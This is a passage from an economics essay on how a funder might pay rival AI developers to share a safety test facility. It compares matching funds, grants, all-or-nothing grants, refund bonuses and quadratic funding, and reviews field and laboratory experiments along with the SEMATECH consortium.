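| 3.5 and 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.45 |

A direct grant that lowered both fees equally would cost as much as the match. The saving comes from directing money to the more doubtful lab, which the founders could also do by lowering only that lab's fee. A match that leaves the fees at 3 and only makes the project larger doesn't reduce either lab's doubts, because success has a fixed value in this example.

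Unequal stakes can also make a direct grant safer than a match. When the stakes were 0.35, 0.2 and 0.2, the cheapest match cost 6 and the cheapest grant cost 8. Under that match, the two less interested developers each pay 3 and get back exactly 3, so each has to be certain that everyone else will join. Under the grant, the keenest developer can open the facility alone, paying 3 and getting back 3.85. It has no reason to expect the other two to contribute, since they would lose money by paying whatever happened. The match therefore saves the funder 2, but it has an equilibrium in which nobody pays, which the grant does not.

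A funder that wants to pay only doubtful developers has to know which ones they are, and every developer has a reason to claim to be doubtful. *Intervention with Screening in Global Games* (Shen and Zou, 2018) proposes offering the same optional subsidy to everyone who joins. Those who accept it would pay a tax if the project succeeds. Developers that are confident of success would turn the subsidy down to avoid the tax, and the most pessimistic would not join even with it. Only those in between would accept, so the funder would not have to identify them itself.

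## Can a conditional payment cost less than either?

A match can cost less than a direct grant because the funder gives less when a developer leaves. An all-or-nothing grant, which the funder pays only if every named developer joins, can cost a third as much as the cheapest match when there are four developers.

Suppose a facility needs $10 million, and each of four developers can contribute $3 million and has a stake of 0.2. Together they could raise $12 million, enough to open the facility, but each recovers its $3 million only if the total reaches $15 million.

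Under the conditions that Chen and colleagues derive, a direct grant could bring in developers only if the total stayed below 13. It brings in none, so the funder has to pay the full 10. A match could keep all four developers only if the total stayed below 13.3, and three only if it stayed below 15. It can keep two at any total below 20, so the cheapest match adds 9 to the 6 that two developers pay, for a total of 15.

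Suppose the funder promises 3 if all four developers join and nothing otherwise. If all four join, the total is 15 and each developer gets back the 3 it put in. If one leaves, the funder pays nothing, and the remaining 9 is not enough to open the facility. The table compares this with two other ways of adding 3.

| How the funder adds 3 | Total if all four join | Total if one leaves | Does the facility still open? |
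|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant of 3 | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| Match at one-quarter | 15 | 11.25 | Yes |
| Grant of 3 only if all four join | 15 | 9 | No |

Chen and colleagues do not analyse the all-or-nothing grant, but their reasoning extends to it. The total has to be large enough for every member, and the developers' own money has to fall short of the threshold if any member leaves. Every coalition that a match can sustain meets the second condition, because remaining contributions that are too small even with the match are also too small without it. An all-or-nothing grant can therefore replace any match at the same cost, just as a match can replace any direct grant that brings in a developer.

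In the original three-developer case, with a threshold of 11, the all-or-nothing grant costs 6, the same as the match. It saves money at lower stakes, such as 0.16, where it costs 9.75 and the funder's best alternative is to pay the full 11. It saves nothing when the stakes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the cheapest offer is still 8, which brings in only the keenest developer.

Lowering the fee is still better if the founders are willing. In the four-developer case, a facility with a budget of 10 is worth 2 to each developer. If the founders charge 2 instead of 3, an ordinary direct grant of 2 is enough to open the facility, though with a budget of 10 instead of 15.

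### What one refusal can do

An all-or-nothing grant makes every developer indispensable, which is also its main weakness. If each of the four has an independent 10 percent chance of being unable to take part, perhaps because of a lawsuit or a change of management, there is only a 66 percent chance that all four can.

The funder can pay more so that the project doesn't need all four developers. A grant of 6 that requires any three of the four would also bring the total to 15, and at least three would be available 95 percent of the time. A grant that requires any two would cost 9, the same as the match. But if the project doesn't need every developer, the founders would again have to settle who pays.

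A developer that knows it is indispensable can also hold out, refusing to sign until it gets better terms. If the funder's only alternative is to pay 10 for the whole facility, it could pay up to 7 more than the promised 3 for the last signature without being worse off. Each of the four developers could demand that 7.

Property developers have the same problem when they need several adjoining plots of land. In laboratory experiments reported in *Who's holding out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2018), participants lost 18.8 percent of the available gains through delays and failed deals. Much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little, so a funder that offers exactly the minimum of 3 may itself cause delays or failed deals. Giving buyers the power to force a sale did not help, as the loss was 19.4 percent. When sellers faced competition from a less valuable substitute plot, failed deals almost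 disappeared and the loss fell to 10.1 percent. A fifth AI developer that could replace any of the four might similarly reduce delays and failed deals for a test facility, even if it were a less desirable member.

The hardest part for the funder is keeping its word. Suppose three developers have paid and the fourth refuses. The funder has promised to withdraw its 3, but the developers' contributions total 9, so it could break its promise and open the facility by adding 1, which is less than the 3 it would pay if all four joined. The developer that refused would end with 5 instead of 3, while the three that paid would get back only 2 each. If the developers foresee this, each will try to be the one that refuses.

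Hall's *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* tested what happens when participants know that a government will provide a public good, funded by compulsory taxes, if voluntary contributions fall short of the threshold. Participants contributed less than in sessions where a shortfall meant a refund and no public good. A government that considers the facility essential to public safety would find it especially hard to convince developers that it would let the project fail. A foundation could give the money to an independent agent, with instructions to return every contribution if a signature is missing at the deadline. That would rule out the cheap rescue, although the foundation could still make a new offer.

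### Paying developers if the project fails

A funder may get no signatures even if everyone trusts it, because a refund doesn't remove the equilibrium in which nobody joins. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The mayor announces that work will start only if everybody agrees to help. Everybody helping is then an equilibrium, but a single mistake floods the town, and anyone who expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by agreeing.

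Tabarrok's remedy, which he calls a dominant assurance contract, is to pay those who agree if too few others do. An entrepreneur offers a contract to N people. If at least K accept, each person who accepted pays a price S and the entrepreneur produces the good. If fewer than K accept, those who accepted pay nothing and each receives a sum F from the entrepreneur.

*Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives a simple example in which a public good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur offers a contract under which each person pays $80, but only if all ten accept. Suppose that if the contract fails, the entrepreneur pays $5 to each person who accepted. Someone who accepts then gains $20 if the other nine accept and $5 if any of them refuses, while someone who refuses gains nothing in either case. Accepting is therefore a dominant strategy, the best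 choice whatever the others do, so all ten accept and the entrepreneur never pays the $5.

This could nearly halve the cost of ensuring that all three developers join. Divide and conquer, which covered two developers' fees in full, cost the funder 8.8. Suppose instead that the funder adds 2 to the facility and pays each developer 0.9 if all three join. If anyone refuses, the funder returns the fees of those that joined and pays them 0.1 each. A developer that joins ends with 3.1 whatever the others do, compared with 3 if it refuses. The funder pays 4.7 if the facility opens and at most 0.2 if it doesn't.

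The funder saves money only if it knows what success is worth to each developer. If the price is higher than that, Tabarrok shows that exactly K − 1 people accept in equilibrium, so the project fails by one signature and those who accepted collect the payments. He also considers a case where people know only their own values, which are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. In a large group, the contract that earns the entrepreneur the most then succeeds only half the time. A charitable funder should do better, because it could accept a loss and charge less. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* likewise argues that these contracts will not raise much money where it is hard to find many people who value the good highly enough.

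Accepting also stops being dominant when the contract needs only some of the group to sign, because anyone who expects enough others to accept would rather stay out. The exception is a club good, such as a test facility's detailed findings, that the entrepreneur withholds from non-payers. Accepting is then dominant however many signatures the contract needs.

### Sharing a bonus among contributors

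*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) adapts the idea to people who can choose how much to pay. If contributions fall short of the threshold, contributors get their money back and share a bonus in proportion to what they offered.

In the earlier example, a facility costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of two developers. With a bonus pool of 1, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to offer nothing, because a developer that offered even a small amount would collect the whole pool. At any total below 10, each developer can increase its share by offering more, which pushes the total up to 10. If each offers 5, the facility opens and each gains 1. A developer that offered slightly less would cause the project to fail and receive only about half of the pool, or 0.5.

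A pool of 3 would be too large. Half of it is 1.5, more than a developer gains from success, so each would prefer funding to fall just short. The pool must be no larger than the project's net value to the contributors, here 12 − 10 = 2. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) states this condition. When it holds, theory predicts that the project always succeeds and nobody receives a bonus.

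A bonus pool of exactly 2 also determines how much each developer pays. If the facility is worth 8 to one developer and 4 to the other, the first will pay at most 6.67 and the second at most 3.33, because above those amounts each would prefer its share of the bonus. The two limits add up to exactly the 10 needed, so no other split works, and each developer pays in proportion to what the facility is worth to it.

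A bonus cannot make up for missing value. In the three-developer case, the funder still has to contribute at least 4.4, and the bonus only replaces the extra money the funder would otherwise spend to make the developers expect success.

### How refund bonuses performed in experiments

In Cason and Zubrickas's 2017 experiment, participants decided once, without seeing what others offered. Cason and Zubrickas report that participants responded to the bonuses in the predicted direction but deviated systematically from the theory.

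Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students in groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and everyone could watch the contributions arrive. If the project failed, all contributors got refunds. For some projects, the refund came with a bonus of 20 percent of the contribution, either for all contributions or only for those made in the first minute.

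| Offer if the project failed | Projects funded | Success rate | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund and 20% bonus | 133 of 220 | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund and 20% bonus for early contributions | 154 of 230 | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Every project was worth funding, with an average value to the group of twice its cost, but a third still failed under the best offer.

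The timing of contributions helps explain the failures. *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) points out that if the bonus doesn't depend on when people pay, everyone has a reason to wait until the deadline. People did wait. With the bonus available throughout, 94 percent of projects got close enough for one person to gain by paying the rest, compared with 65 percent without a bonus. But they typically got that close only in the last ten seconds, which left little time to settle who would pay the rest.

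Cason and colleagues paid an average of 21 per project in bonuses when the bonus was available throughout, and 13 when it was only for early contributions. Smaller bonuses cost less, but fewer projects succeeded. With a 10 percent bonus for early contributions, 49 percent did.

A newer experiment by the same three economists, summarised by Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), is closer to the situation of a developer facing a fixed fee. Owners of separate assets could accept or refuse an offer to sell. The sale required several owners to accept, and an owner who held out could earn more than one who sold. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised acceptances by 35 percent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often with the bonus as without it.

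Who pays the bonus may also matter. In *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), each project needed two investors, neither of whom knew for certain whether it was good. When entrepreneurs could choose to risk their own money on a bonus, they offered one for 70 percent of good projects and 31 percent of bad ones. Investors funded 46 percent of the good projects in that case, but only 17.5 percent when the experimenters assigned bonuses at random. The entrepreneurs' bonus was informative because they knew the project and would lose money if it failed. Developers that doubt a new facility's tests should therefore find a bonus from its founders more reassuring than one from a distant foundation.

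A bonus could also attract a developer that doesn't want the facility. A commenter on the essay *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem* warns that people may pledge in the hope of a bonus and even sabotage the contract to get it. With only a few developers, one that had signed could quietly encourage another to refuse. A smaller bonus would reduce this temptation, but the experiments suggest it would also reduce the benefit.

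### Quadratic funding

An all-or-nothing grant depends on a list or number of members that the funder chooses in advance. Quadratic funding makes the funder's payment depend on how many contribute and how evenly, without a fixed list. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it for choosing among many projects. Total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

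T = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The funder pays the difference between T and the total contributed. If one developer contributes 9, T is 9 and the funder adds nothing. If three contribute 3 each, T is (3 × √3)² = 27 and the funder adds 18.

The formula is meant to correct each contributor's incentive. When three developers contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them raises total funding by about $3. Each developer therefore weighs the dollar it gives against three times its own benefit from a dollar of funding, which equals the benefit to all three if their stakes are the same. However, the formula includes only the contributors' benefits and leaves out the public's benefit from safer AI.

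In the original three-developer case, the formula costs the funder 18, compared with 6 for the linear match and 11 for paying the whole cost. It produces a much larger facility, but a funder that only wants the facility open is overpaying. Lower fees don't fully solve this, because with three equal contributors the funder always pays two-thirds of the total. For a facility that costs 11, the funder would pay 7.3, compared with only 4.4 if fees were based on what the facility is worth to each developer.

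A funder can instead pay a fixed fraction of the subsidy given by the quadratic formula. If the fraction is one-third, the funder adds 6 to the three contributions of 3, for a total of 15, the same as with the linear match. If one developer leaves, the linear match adds 4 to the remaining 6, while the scaled quadratic formula adds only 2.

In the four-developer case, this steeper fall cuts the funder's cost. The one-third version can keep three developers in for 6, while the linear match can keep only two, for 9. The all-or-nothing grant still costs only 3, because the funder withdraws all of it when one developer leaves.

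Rewarding projects for having several contributors also encourages collusion. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) gives an example of two contributors who each have $1 million and a project of their own. If each funds only its own project, neither gets any matching money. If they both split their money equally between the two projects, each project receives $2 million, half of it from the funder. The contributors have to trust each other, because one whose partner doesn't reciprocate has given away $500,000. Pasquini notes that the incentive to collude weakens when the matching pool is limited, since there is less money to capture.

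A single contributor can also pretend to be several. A developer that gives 9 attracts no matching money, but it would attract 18 if it could pass the 9 off as three contributions of 3. Buterin and colleagues recommend checking identities, auditing small groups that make large contributions, and imposing penalties much larger than the fraud. The leading AI developers are such a group, and their identities are easy to check, but a funder would also have to decide whether a subsidiary, or a research institute that depends on one company's money, counts as a separate contributor.

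### Trout's proposal for safety research

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using quadratic funding to let AI developers direct public money for safety research. The funding would be part of a compulsory government insurance programme for disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. The government would estimate the risks by surveying independent experts and the developers, with payments designed to reward honest answers.

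Some of the fees would then return to the industry as research funding. Developers and their research partners would propose projects, each developer would contribute to the ones it found useful, and the government would top up the contributions according to the quadratic formula. Developers would have a reason to choose well because research that reduced the estimated risks would also reduce their fees. Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, since developers would already know from the survey questions which risks the government wanted them to address.

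The scheme suits research better than a single test facility. Separate research projects can succeed at many sizes, and a government may not know which of them are useful, so support from several rival developers is evidence of a project's value. For a facility with a known threshold, the government needs a particular set of companies to pay, and an all-or-nothing grant can get them to do so for less money.

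The fees would also change who bears the cost. A developer that refuses to contribute to a charitable match keeps its money, but under Trout's scheme it would still have paid the compulsory fee, and other developers would decide which research that money supported. That gives it a reason to take part even if it has little interest in the projects its rivals prefer. It also gives two developers with favourite projects a reason to trade contributions. Trout accepts that the scheme would need defences against collusion and fraud, and more testing of quadratic funding in practice.

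## What happened when matches and grants were tested on people?

In theory, a match and a direct grant should work equally well if they leave contributors with the same amount to raise. Rondeau and List tested this in the Sierra Club appeal described earlier and in a similar laboratory game. Both promised refunds if the total fell short of a threshold.

### The same money as a gift or a match

The club sent each of 3,000 supporters one of four letters, chosen at random. Two letters made the offers described earlier, a lead gift (seed money) of $2,500 and a one-to-one match up to the same amount. The other two mentioned no outside money. One gave a goal of $5,000, and the other gave a goal of $2,500 while the club covered the rest without telling supporters.

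| Letter | Needed from supporters | Raised | Share of need | Donors | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead gift of $2,500 | $2,500 | $1,620 | 65% | 37 | $43.78 |
| One-to-one match up to $2,500 | $2,500 | $1,235 | 49% | 36 | $34.31 |
| No outside money, goal of $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,375 | 28% | 30 | $45.83 |
| No outside money, goal of $2,500 | $2,500 | $945 | 38% | 34 | $27.79 |

The lead gift raised $385 more than the match, but with fewer than 40 donors per letter, the difference could easily be due to chance. No group reached its threshold. The club had expected 13 to 14 percent of supporters to give an average of more than $50, but only 4 to 5 percent gave anything. A regular appeal the club ran at the same time did even worse, so the experiment probably didn't cause the poor results.

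In a laboratory experiment, students in groups of six each had $12 to keep or contribute to a group fund. If the fund reached $45, every member received 20 cents for each dollar in it. The payoffs were the same as in the three-developer case, including the stake of 0.2, except that students could contribute any amount. Some groups had no help, while others had an "outside investor" who either put in $22.50 at the start or matched the first $22.50 that students contributed.

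Rondeau and List report how much the students contributed but not how often groups succeeded, so the last column of the table is an estimate. It is based on the average and spread of the 48 contributions under each offer and assumes a normal distribution.

| Outside money | Average contribution | Average total from six members | Needed from members | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
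| None | $7.53 | $45.18 | $45.00 | About 50% |
| Lead gift of $22.50 | $6.84 | $41.04 | $22.50 | About 99% |
| One-to-one match up to $22.50 | $5.76 | $34.56 | $22.50 | About 94% |

Students contributed the most when they had no outside money, but those groups were also the most likely to fail. Their average total was barely above the threshold, so about half the groups would have fallen short. Matches and grants lowered contributions, but they lowered the amount that members had to raise by much more. Contributions alone are therefore a poor measure of either offer, since both made the project more likely to succeed.

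The six stakes add up to 1.2, so in theory these groups could have paid for the project themselves. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the cheapest offer costs nothing. In practice, the $22.50 greatly increased reliability. It was probably more than the groups needed, because members contributed an average of $18.54 more than the minimum with the lead gift and $12.06 more with the match.

Student groups that received outside money contributed less of their own than groups that had no help, by 18 cents for each dollar of the lead gift and 47 cents for each dollar of the match. Only the second reduction is statistically significant. The difference between the lead gift and the match, at $6.84 against $5.76, falls just short of significance.

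This difference is odd because, as in the Sierra Club's appeal, the two offers created the same financial incentives. Rondeau and List also ran a version with no outside investor and a threshold of $22.50, in which success was still worth $9 to each member. The incentives were again the same, but students contributed $7.33, significantly more than with the match. These students took part at a different time from the others, which may explain some of the gap. But the way a funder describes an offer seems to matter, perhaps because students who hear that the investor will double their money feel that they can give less.

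The way a subsidy is described can also favor a match. *Matching Contributions and the Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (Baker, Walker and Williams, 2006) cites an experiment by Eckel and Grossman in which charities received more under a match than under a rebate worth the same to donors. A participation subsidy resembles a rebate because it returns part of the fee to the developer that paid it.

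### Lead gifts as evidence of quality

The field and laboratory results differed most clearly in how people responded to the size of the goal. When the Sierra Club mentioned no outside money, the average gift was 65 percent higher with a goal of $5,000 than with a goal of $2,500. In the laboratory, halving the threshold while leaving the benefit at $9 made almost no difference to contributions. The students there knew exactly how much they would receive if the threshold was met. Rondeau and List suggest that the club's supporters, who could not be sure what the school programme was worth, took the higher cost as a sign of a better programme.

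A lead gift may work in the same way. The economist Vesterlund proposed that when donors are unsure about a charity, a large early gift persuades them that somebody has looked into it and thinks it is good. The Sierra Club's results fit this theory. Supporters had to raise $2,500 in both cases, but the average gift was $43.78 when the club announced the lead gift and $27.79 when it covered half the cost without announcing it. In the laboratory, where participants could learn nothing about the project's value from the lead gift, it did not increase contributions.

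List and Lucking-Reiley found a much larger effect in their Florida appeal. They divided households into six groups and asked each group to help pay for a separate $3,000 computer. The university had already covered 10, 33 or 67 percent of each computer's cost.

| Seed money | Needed from 500 households | Raised without a refund offer | Raised with a refund offer | Households that gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
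| $300 | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | 3.7% |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | 6.4% |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.2% |

More households gave as the seed money increased, and the average gift rose from about $15 to about $40. Andreoni's theory, in which seed money works by removing the equilibrium where nobody gives, does not explain this well. A refund should also remove that equilibrium, since donors get their money back if the appeal fails. Seed money should then make little difference to the groups with a refund offer, but their donations rose from $379 to $1,775. List and Lucking-Reiley consider Vesterlund's explanation more promising. They also suggest that donors may treat the seed money as a guide to how much they should give.

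The experiment also shows why a funder should not judge an offer by the donations it attracts. Raising the seed money from $300 to $2,000 cost $1,700 per computer and brought in only about $1,340 more in gifts, so it lost money as a way to raise cash. But only the groups with $2,000 in seed money reached their goals, so the larger offer was better for a funder who wanted the computers.

Offering a refund did not change which groups reached their goal. Both groups with $2,000 in seed money reached it, and the other four did not. The university had to return the donations in two of the three refund groups, so it kept only $1,775 from those three. It kept $2,492 from the three groups without refunds, where donations went to other expenses if the goal was missed.

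### Why a match can reduce what donors pay

A match makes giving cheaper, and people usually buy more of something when its price falls, but they do not always spend more on it. Suppose a donor would give $100 without a match. With a one-to-one match, the donor might want the charity to receive $150, which now costs the donor only $75. The charity gains $50 but the donor pays $25 less, which is one way outside money can crowd out private giving.

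Several experiments have tested matching on appeals that had no threshold, where every donation was useful. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List wrote to over 50,000 people who had previously given to a nonprofit. A match increased the number who gave and the revenue per letter. But offering $2 or $3 for each dollar worked no better than offering $1, so a funder offering $3 would have paid three times as much for the same donations.

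Karlan and List compared the match with an appeal that mentioned no outside donor, so some of its effect may have come from learning about the donor rather than from the lower price of giving. An appeal by the Bavarian State Opera separated these effects. *Testing consumer theory* describes how the opera wrote to over 25,000 people in June 2006 about a project for disadvantaged children. All of them were told that an anonymous donor was supporting the project. The comparison group read that the donor had given €60,000, while others received various offers to match their gifts. Huck and Rasul, who studied the appeal, found that matching led people to give less of their own money. A charity in this position does better to announce the €60,000 and leave out the match.

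More recent evidence points the same way but is weaker. In a 2022 study of funding appeals, *Voluntary ‘donations’ versus reward-oriented ‘contributions’*, an anonymous donor added €5 to every gift that arrived before a deadline. People who gave in time for the match gave less of their own money than those who gave later. But people chose when to give, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

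*Community Involvement in Public Goods Provision* (Walker, 2011) describes an experiment in four villages in Ghana in which matching increased donations. About 600 villagers received a small payment in each of five rounds for taking part in a survey, and could give some of it to a project their village had chosen, such as a maternity ward. Before deciding, each person randomly drew a token that set their match at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times their donation. The two highest rates raised donations by about 8 to 10 pesewas (hundredths of a Ghanaian cedi), compared with an overall average donation of 70. This increase was expensive, because a two-to-one match on a 70-pesewa donation costs the funder 140 pesewas.

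In the last two rounds, Walker also set a fundraising target for each village and promised to refund those rounds' donations if the village missed it. He estimates that this raised donations by 22 to 33 pesewas, two to three times as much as the highest match rates did. This estimate is less reliable than his estimate for the match because every village got its target at the same time, when the survey payments were also larger. All four villages reached their targets, with some help from uncollected survey payments.

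### Money that depends on what the group does

Baker and colleagues compared three ways of adding the same amount of outside money. Groups of four students played ten rounds, with 25 tokens each per round. A student could keep a token, which was worth 1 cent, or put it in a group account, which paid 0.6 cents to every member. An outside source could add up to 60 tokens to the account:

- In the baseline, it added 60 whatever the students did, like a direct grant.
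- With lump-sum matching, it added 60 only if the students contributed at least 60 themselves, much like an all-or-nothing grant.
- With one-to-one matching, it added a token for each one that the students contributed, up to 60.

A purely selfish student should contribute nothing in the baseline, because each token put in the account returns only 0.6 cents to the contributor. The one-to-one match doubles this to 1.2 cents, so selfish students should contribute until they have used up the match. With lump-sum matching, it is an equilibrium for the students to contribute exactly 60 tokens in total, but also for them to contribute nothing.

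Students contributed around 60 tokens a round even in the baseline. Lump-sum matching increased this by about 9 tokens. One-to-one matching increased it by only 2.5, which could be due to chance. Groups received the full 60 tokens in 82 percent of rounds with lump-sum matching and 61 percent with one-to-one matching.

Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a group lost by falling short. Under the lump-sum offer, a group that contributed 59 tokens instead of 60 lost all 60 outside tokens, or 36 cents per member. Under the one-to-one match, it lost only one outside token, or 0.6 cents per member. Lump-sum matching also made zero contributions less common, and contributions did not drop in the last two rounds as they did under the other offers.

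The lump-sum offer cost the outside source about 49 tokens a round on average, compared with 60 in the baseline. Students contributed about 9 tokens more, so the total in the account was roughly the same. The students were slightly worse off than in the baseline because they lost so much in the rounds where they fell short. A conditional grant would therefore save a funder money, but part of the saving would come from not paying groups that fell short.

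A condition on the grant may add less for a test facility than it did in this game. The students' account paid out at any size, so the lump-sum offer created a threshold. A facility that cannot open below $11 million already has one, which gives developers a strong reason not to fall short.

In *Do Beliefs about Peers Matter for Donation Matching?*, Gee and Schreck (2017) tied outside money to the number of donors instead of the amount they gave. They wrote to 2,567 former students of an educational programme. Some were offered an ordinary one-to-one match. Others were told that they were in a group of ten and that a donor would add $50 if at least one, two or three of the ten gave.

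With no outside money, 1.6 percent of people gave, compared with 2.3 percent under the ordinary match and 3.7 percent when the $50 depended on three donors. The 3.7 percent is more than double the rate with no outside money, but it represents only 11 people, and its difference from the ordinary match could be due to chance. No group that needed two or three donors got them, so the funder who made those offers paid nothing. The charity still kept the individual gifts, but a project that needed three donors to go ahead would have failed every time.

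Gee and Schreck then ran a laboratory version that is closer to a developer's decision about whether to pay a fixed fee. One hundred students, in groups of ten, could each give $5 to a charity or keep it. The charity would receive another $50 if the number of students who gave in a group reached a threshold. Every student made a decision for each threshold.

| Donors needed out of ten | Students who gave | Share of $50 bonuses earned |
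|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 24% | – |
| 1 | 39% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 43% | 60% |
| 7 | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 42% | 0% |

Every offer increased giving, but the bonus became much harder to earn as the threshold rose. When all ten students in a group had to give, 42 percent of students gave and no group earned the bonus. This is a concern for the all-or-nothing grant in the last section, which saves the funder the most money when it requires every developer to join. The concern is weaker for three or four companies that can talk to each other than for ten students who could not.

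Students who rated their chance of being pivotal 10 percentage points higher were about 2 points more likely to give. However, their beliefs were often wrong. If each student had given independently at the rates in the table, the chance of being pivotal would have been about 7 percent when the charity needed three donors, 26 percent when it needed five and almost zero when it needed ten. Yet the share who gave barely changed across these thresholds. Companies that study an offer for months should respond more closely to whether they are pivotal, so their behavior should be closer to what Chen and colleagues assume.

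### Paying two players out of six

A funder can also pay some participants and hope the rest follow. Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, tested this in a game with 288 people in groups of six. The game is based on airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs, when one airline's unscreened bag can end up on another's plane.

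In each of 20 rounds, a player could pay 32 units of a made-up currency for protection. An unprotected player could lose 100 directly, and any player, protected or not, could lose 100 because someone else was unprotected. If nobody else paid, a player would lose 99 on average by paying, including the 32 for protection, and 80 by not paying. If all five others paid, the average losses were 32 and 40. If four others paid, the average loss was the same either way. "Everyone pays" and "nobody pays" were therefore both equilibria, but everyone was much better off when everyone paid.

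Gong and colleagues gave two of the six players a subsidy of 22 each, which cut their cost to 10 and made protection worthwhile for them whatever the others did. A third player would still lose more by paying for protection (81) than by refusing it (69). Guaranteeing success by divide and conquer would have taken payments of 19, 16, 12 and 7 to four players, or 54 in total. The actual subsidies cost 44 and relied on the other four players becoming more optimistic.

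Groups with the subsidy usually coordinated better and earned more in total than groups without it. *The Role of Subsidies in Coordination Games with Interconnected Risk* (2014), the published version of the study, reports that the players who received no subsidy also cooperated more. This supports Sákovics and Steiner's idea that a funder can get a whole group to cooperate by paying only some of its members. The experiment did not test which players to subsidize, because all six were in the same position.

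In similar games tested in *Interdependent security experiments*, groups without a subsidy rarely reached the equilibrium in which everyone pays for protection.

The organisers of a project can change the order in which people commit instead of paying anyone. In *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Longo, 2025), each group had three members with 48 tokens each and a "star" with 76. A project needed 132 tokens to succeed, so at least three of the four had to contribute. The group could choose among twelve projects, and the star preferred a different one from the other members.

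Groups did better when the star contributed before or after the others than when everyone contributed at once. Going first worked best when the other three members favored several different projects, because the star's contribution gave them something to agree on. If they already favored the same project, the star did more good by going last and filling the remaining gap. In both cases, the star paid more than the others, but not an excessive share.

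Corazzini and colleagues suggest that seed money should suit donors who have not agreed on a project, while matching funds should suit donors who have agreed on one but fear it will fail. This extrapolates from their results, since the experiment had no outside funder and no match. The finding about timing applies more directly to AI developers. If they still disagree about what a shared testing body should do, an early commitment from the richest company could settle the question. Once they agree, that company may do more good by promising to cover the last part of the budget.

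### After the outside money ends

A test facility needs new funding every year, so a funder has to consider what developers will do when the outside money stops. The evidence is mixed. Rondeau and List cite an experiment by Meier in which a match increased donations while it lasted, but people gave so much less afterwards that the charity ended up with less overall.

Gong and colleagues had their groups play another 20 rounds after removing the subsidy. Most groups continued to cooperate at a high level in the version where players risked losing 100, but cooperation declined in the version where they lost the average amount for certain. Gong and colleagues suggest that the subsidy in the version with certain losses had replaced other reasons to cooperate, so players had less reason to continue once it was gone. A safety facility lowers the chance of an accident, so it is more like the version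 with risk.

Gee and Schreck found no sign of a later drop in giving. The following year, 7.4 percent of those who had received the three-donor offer gave, compared with 6.1 percent of those who had received the ordinary letter. The year after that, the figures were 10 percent and 9.3 percent.

### From donors and students to AI companies

The field experiments are a poor guide to how a few companies would behave. A Sierra Club supporter who gave $45 towards a $2,500 target, in a group of 750, had almost no chance of deciding whether the appeal succeeded, whereas any one of three developers sharing a facility could decide whether the project succeeded. Donors also give partly because giving feels good, and they may rely on a lead gift to judge a charity, while AI companies can judge a testing facility for themselves.

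The laboratory groups of four to six are closer in size to a group of AI developers, but their members were more generous than theory predicts. In Baker and colleagues' baseline, students contributed around 60 of their 100 tokens, whereas a selfish player would have contributed none. A company that has to justify its spending to shareholders may be less generous, although it may also care about its reputation and future dealings with other developers.

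People contributed more when the outside money depended on what they did as a group, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to AI developers. It appeared in experiments by Baker and colleagues and by Gee and Schreck, and it relies on incentives that a company can calculate rather than on feelings about giving. Crowding out should also carry over where developers can choose how much to pay. The advantage of lead gifts over matches probably won't, because it was uncertain even among the Sierra Club's supporters and seems to depend on donors being unsure what they are paying for.

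None of these experiments tests the case in which Chen and colleagues find that a match is cheaper. That case requires a fixed fee, a project whose value grows with its budget and a match that continues past the threshold. Rondeau and List's match stopped at the threshold. The one-to-one match in Baker and colleagues' game also stopped there, after adding 60 tokens. People in both experiments could choose how much to pay, as could the villagers in Ghana.

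A simple experiment could compare the two directly. Three players could each have 3 tokens to contribute or keep, with a threshold of 11 and a stake of 0.21. Some groups would get a two-thirds match and others a direct grant of 6. In theory, as in the three-developer case, the match can succeed and the grant cannot, although both cost the funder 6 if all three players join. Real people might reverse this result, because two generous players would be enough to reach the threshold with the grant, while the match would need all three.

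## How have rival firms' joint projects been funded in practice?

American chip makers ran a joint project with matching public money for about eight years. Over 1987 and 1988, fourteen of them, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, a consortium that worked on improving chip manufacturing. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) calls it perhaps the most significant private research consortium since a 1984 law made such groups easier to form.

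### SEMATECH's dues and the government's match

SEMATECH's members had been losing sales to Japanese rivals, and the US Department of Defense feared having to depend on foreign chips. The consortium's budget was about $200 million a year. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a plan for the federal government to contribute $100 million a year for five years and for the members to pay at least half of the budget. The U.S. Code's *Grants to Sematech* capped federal, state and local money together at half the cost of the consortium's research.

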